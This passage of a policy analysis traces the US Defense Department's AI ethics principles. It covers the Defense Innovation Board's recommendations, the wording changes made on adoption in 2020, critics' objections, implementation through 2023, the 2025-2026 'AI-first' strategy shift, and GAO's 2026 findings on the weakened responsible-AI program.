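The clearest link between the Board's report and the strategy is in recommendation 11. A footnote to it quotes page 15 of the strategy's public summary, where the Department promised to invest in "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure AI". As a first step, the Board proposed that the under secretary for research and engineering work with the services' research offices to form a Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative project on AI safety, security and robustness. The Board did not specify a budget or deadline.

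This is the only recommendation for which the main report cites the ethics chapter, and the footnote also cites the government's national plan for AI research. The other matches in the table are based on similar subject matter, so they do not show that the Board was working from the strategy's list.

The Board hoped its work would help shape international norms, but it did not recommend that the Department promote or negotiate guidelines with other countries. On civilian casualties, it wrote that using AI to support commanders' decisions was consistent with their duty to take precautions for civilians, but it proposed no project to that end. Both gaps are understandable because the Department had asked for ethics principles, not a plan to carry out the whole chapter.

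The remaining recommendations correspond to other parts of the strategy or to none. The Board wanted the Department to develop AI engineering as a discipline (3) and to train staff at every level (4), for which it cited the strategy's workforce chapter. It also proposed creating a senior steering committee (2) and classifying AI uses by risk (9).

The Board disagreed with the strategy's definition of AI, which takes human intelligence as the benchmark. In the supporting document, it objected that many of the strategy's examples, such as recognizing patterns and learning, are not specifically human, since other mammals and even bees and ants do some of them. It also saw a danger in expecting a machine to think like a person. In the main report, it wrote more diplomatically that its own broader definition did not rule out the strategy's. The criticism had little effect, and GAO still gave the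 2018 wording as the Department's definition in October 2026.

### What changed on adoption

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020, and the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported the decision on the 24th. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, said that the adoption "aligns with" the strategy's objective that the US military lead in AI ethics and the lawful use of AI. The Department had promised to articulate guiding principles, and in that narrow sense it had now kept its promise, though the announcement did not say so. Dana Deasy, the Chief Information Officer, credited the Board with recommendations that "led to the adoption".

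The Department kept the names of all five of the Board's principles and most of their substance. It replaced "should" with "will" throughout, which turned the Board's advice into commitments. Other changes made the principles less demanding, and the Department did not explain them in the announcement.

Under the Board's version of "responsible", human beings would be responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The Department changed "human beings" to "DoD personnel", added "care" to "judgment", and removed "outcomes". The removal matters most because an officer could use a system carefully and it could still kill the wrong people. The Board's text makes clear that someone remains responsible for that result. The Department's text mentions responsibility only for developing, deploying and using the system, so it leaves open whether anyone is responsible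 for the result, though military law may still hold a commander accountable.

For "governable", the Board wanted systems that could avoid "unintended harm or disruption", with "human or automated" means of shutting down any that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The Department replaced "harm or disruption" with the broader "consequences", and dropped both "human or automated" and the mention of escalation. The Board's wording did not guarantee a human off switch, since an automated one would have been enough. Dropping escalation is a bigger change, because provoking an enemy by mistake is a particularly military danger, and engineers might not look for it if it isn't named.

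The Department broadened the "traceable" principle by extending the required understanding from "technical experts" to "relevant personnel", which could include the people who operate a system. But it weakened the "equitable" principle by promising to "minimize" unintended bias, where the Board had wanted to "avoid" it.

### Objections to the principles

Critics thought the principles were too vague to constrain anyone. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) called them hazy, with little detail on how they would apply on the battlefield, and said "appropriate levels of judgment and care" could be read in many ways. Directive 3000.09 has the same problem because it also uses the phrase "appropriate levels" without defining it.

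The principles also lacked legal force. They began as advice that the Department was free to ignore, and Esper adopted them by memorandum. The announcement mentions no penalty for a project that fails to follow them.

The Board had anticipated both complaints in its report. It wrote that many organizations' AI principles had raised "more questions than answers" about the limits of use, and that no organization could claim to have solved the problems its own principles raised, because AI engineering was still immature. On this view, the detail would have to come from better tests, benchmarks and training, so the Board attached recommendations on all three.

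On the question of legal force, the Board said the principles built on rules that already bound the military, including the Constitution and the law of war. It cited the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had sailed more than 162 million miles without a reactor accident, as an example of the Department's safety culture. The Board added that it was not arguing for AI in the nuclear enterprise.

The first answer is better than the second. Detailed technical rules written in 2019 would probably have aged badly, and general principles can guide the people who write later rules. But the Board conceded in a footnote that the law of war does not apply to every situation in which the Department might use AI. Where it doesn't apply, the Department must rely more on the principles, with less law to support them. The reactor comparison is also limited, since the Board described practical AI as "often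 brittle". The Navy's safety record shows that the Department can manage a dangerous technology well, but not that it would do so with AI while trying to adopt it quickly.

### The recommendations on oversight

Five recommendations dealt with who would put the principles into practice. The Board assigned four of them (1, 9, 10 and 12) to the Center and the other, on the steering committee, to the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

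The Department carried out the Board's first recommendation, to issue the principles through official channels, when Esper signed his memorandum. The Board had wanted policies that would "ensure the lasting nature" of the principles. A memorandum is a fairly weak way to do that, but later officials built on it.

Recommendation 2 called for a senior committee that would report directly to the Deputy Secretary and have a specific duty to keep the strategy's execution and the Department's AI projects consistent with the principles. The Department came close to adopting this. The Center already had an executive steering group for AI, and in 2022 the office that replaced the Center, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, gained a governing council of four-star rank. The council differed from the Board's proposal in that the officer ran it and it oversaw data and analytics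 as well as AI.

Recommendation 10 asked the Center to assess how well the Department was applying the principles, as part of the oversight that section 238 required. The Department assigned this work, making the Center the focal point for coordinating the principles in 2020 and making its successor office responsible in 2022 for "enabling, assessing, and tracking" what the Department now called responsible AI. GAO later found serious problems with the office's work.

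It is unclear whether the Center ever produced the risk classification (9) or held the annual conference (12). The classification would have been especially useful because it was a practical way to reconcile the strategy's promises of speed and safety. The Board wanted it to speed up mature, low-risk uses and direct more scrutiny to immature or dangerous ones.

### From principles to tasks, 2021 to 2023

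On 26 May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum and set out six tenets for applying them. A working council then turned the tenets into a plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which the Department issued in June 2022 (Department of Defense, 2022). GAO counts 64 lines of effort in the plan.

The pathway was much more specific than the ethics chapter of the 2018 summary, because the Department assigned each task to particular offices. More than two years after adopting the principles, officials still had to find a way for users and developers to report concerns about how the Department was applying them. The Department also had not decided whether to review warfighting systems for consistency with the principles. Officials had to "explore whether a review procedure is needed" and consider how much such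 reviews might delay development.

Another task was to add guidance on the principles to Directive 3000.09. The Department revised the directive in 2023, adding what Breaking Defense described as paragraphs of ethical principles that new weapons programs must follow. This gave ethics a firmer place in policy than a memorandum could, at least for autonomous weapons. Experts told the publication that the revision clarified the approval process but did not impose major new limits.

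In November 2023 the Department replaced the 2018 strategy with its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*. According to GAO, the new strategy supported responsible AI through better data management. The promise to lead in military ethics outlasted the 2018 strategy because the principles had their own memoranda and implementation plan by then.

### The change of direction in 2025 and 2026

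On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The stated purpose was to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). As a side effect, the official in charge of the principles no longer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, although the Board had wanted oversight to do so.

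Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the policy on 9 January 2026 with a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which set out to make the Department an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The 2018 strategy had also put adoption first, but it did not call for accepting a safety risk in exchange for speed.

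The memorandum redefines "Responsible AI" under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and wanted models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Defense One counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy was meant to eliminate, but the memorandum lists testing, certification, contracting and other policies as blockers, not ethics.

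Hegseth neither mentioned nor rescinded the five principles. The "any lawful use" clause targets limits that companies place on their products, so it does not cancel those the Department places on itself. Other parts of the memorandum threaten the principles more directly. Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his directives, and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Since the principles rest on a memorandum rather than a statute, the board could presumably waive most requirements based on them, including some of the testing that makes a system "reliable".

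President Trump's June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is closer to the principles in substance but does not cite them. It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which resembles the principle that AI be "governable". But it also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system on which the military depends without the government's knowledge and approval. The Department probably sought principles in 2018 partly to win over companies with ethical doubts, but by 2026 the government was also using contracts to limit how such companies could act on those doubts.

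The president gave the Department until early September to update Directive 3000.09, which has established the principles more firmly than any other document. There is no clear public sign that it has done so. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared the Department was moving too fast to consider the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. A Department official told the outlet that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully, which is close to the "responsible" principle the Department adopted in 2020.

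In October, the Department's contracting policy office sent acquisition leaders guidance on the president's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Whether the principles are still in force

The principles appear to remain official policy. GAO's report of 14 October 2026 describes responsible AI, in the present tense, as the Department's way of implementing them. It also names the Chief Digital and AI Officer as the lead official for them and treats Hegseth's memorandum as the latest step in a continuing policy. This is good evidence, since GAO had just audited the program, but the order to align older guidance with the new strategy could change the principles' status.

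The program behind the principles is in poor condition. The responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's report. Officials blamed other priorities. Staff from four parts of the Department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The council still had no charter, although the 2022 pathway had called for one. The lapse began before Hegseth's strategy changed the policy in January 2026, so the strategy cannot be the original cause.

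The Department authorized ten responsible AI posts in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO thought the Department was unlikely to fill the rest.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, whose uses included identifying targets and processing surveillance. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets of 2021. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the Department had reported by February, and some were at an early stage. Still, the answers suggest that a project can go ahead without meeting the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the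 2021 document was "a memo" and "not a department instruction". Critics had seen much the same weakness in the principles themselves.

The Department agreed to define the council's role and meeting schedule and to address the staffing shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published its report.

### The end of the Board

The Defense Innovation Board no longer exists as a separate body. On 29 January 2026 Hegseth approved its merger with the much older Defense Science Board, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The merger was meant to replace "indecisive overlapping groups" with faster advice. By May the Department of War had made 33 appointments to the combined Science, Technology and Innovation Board.
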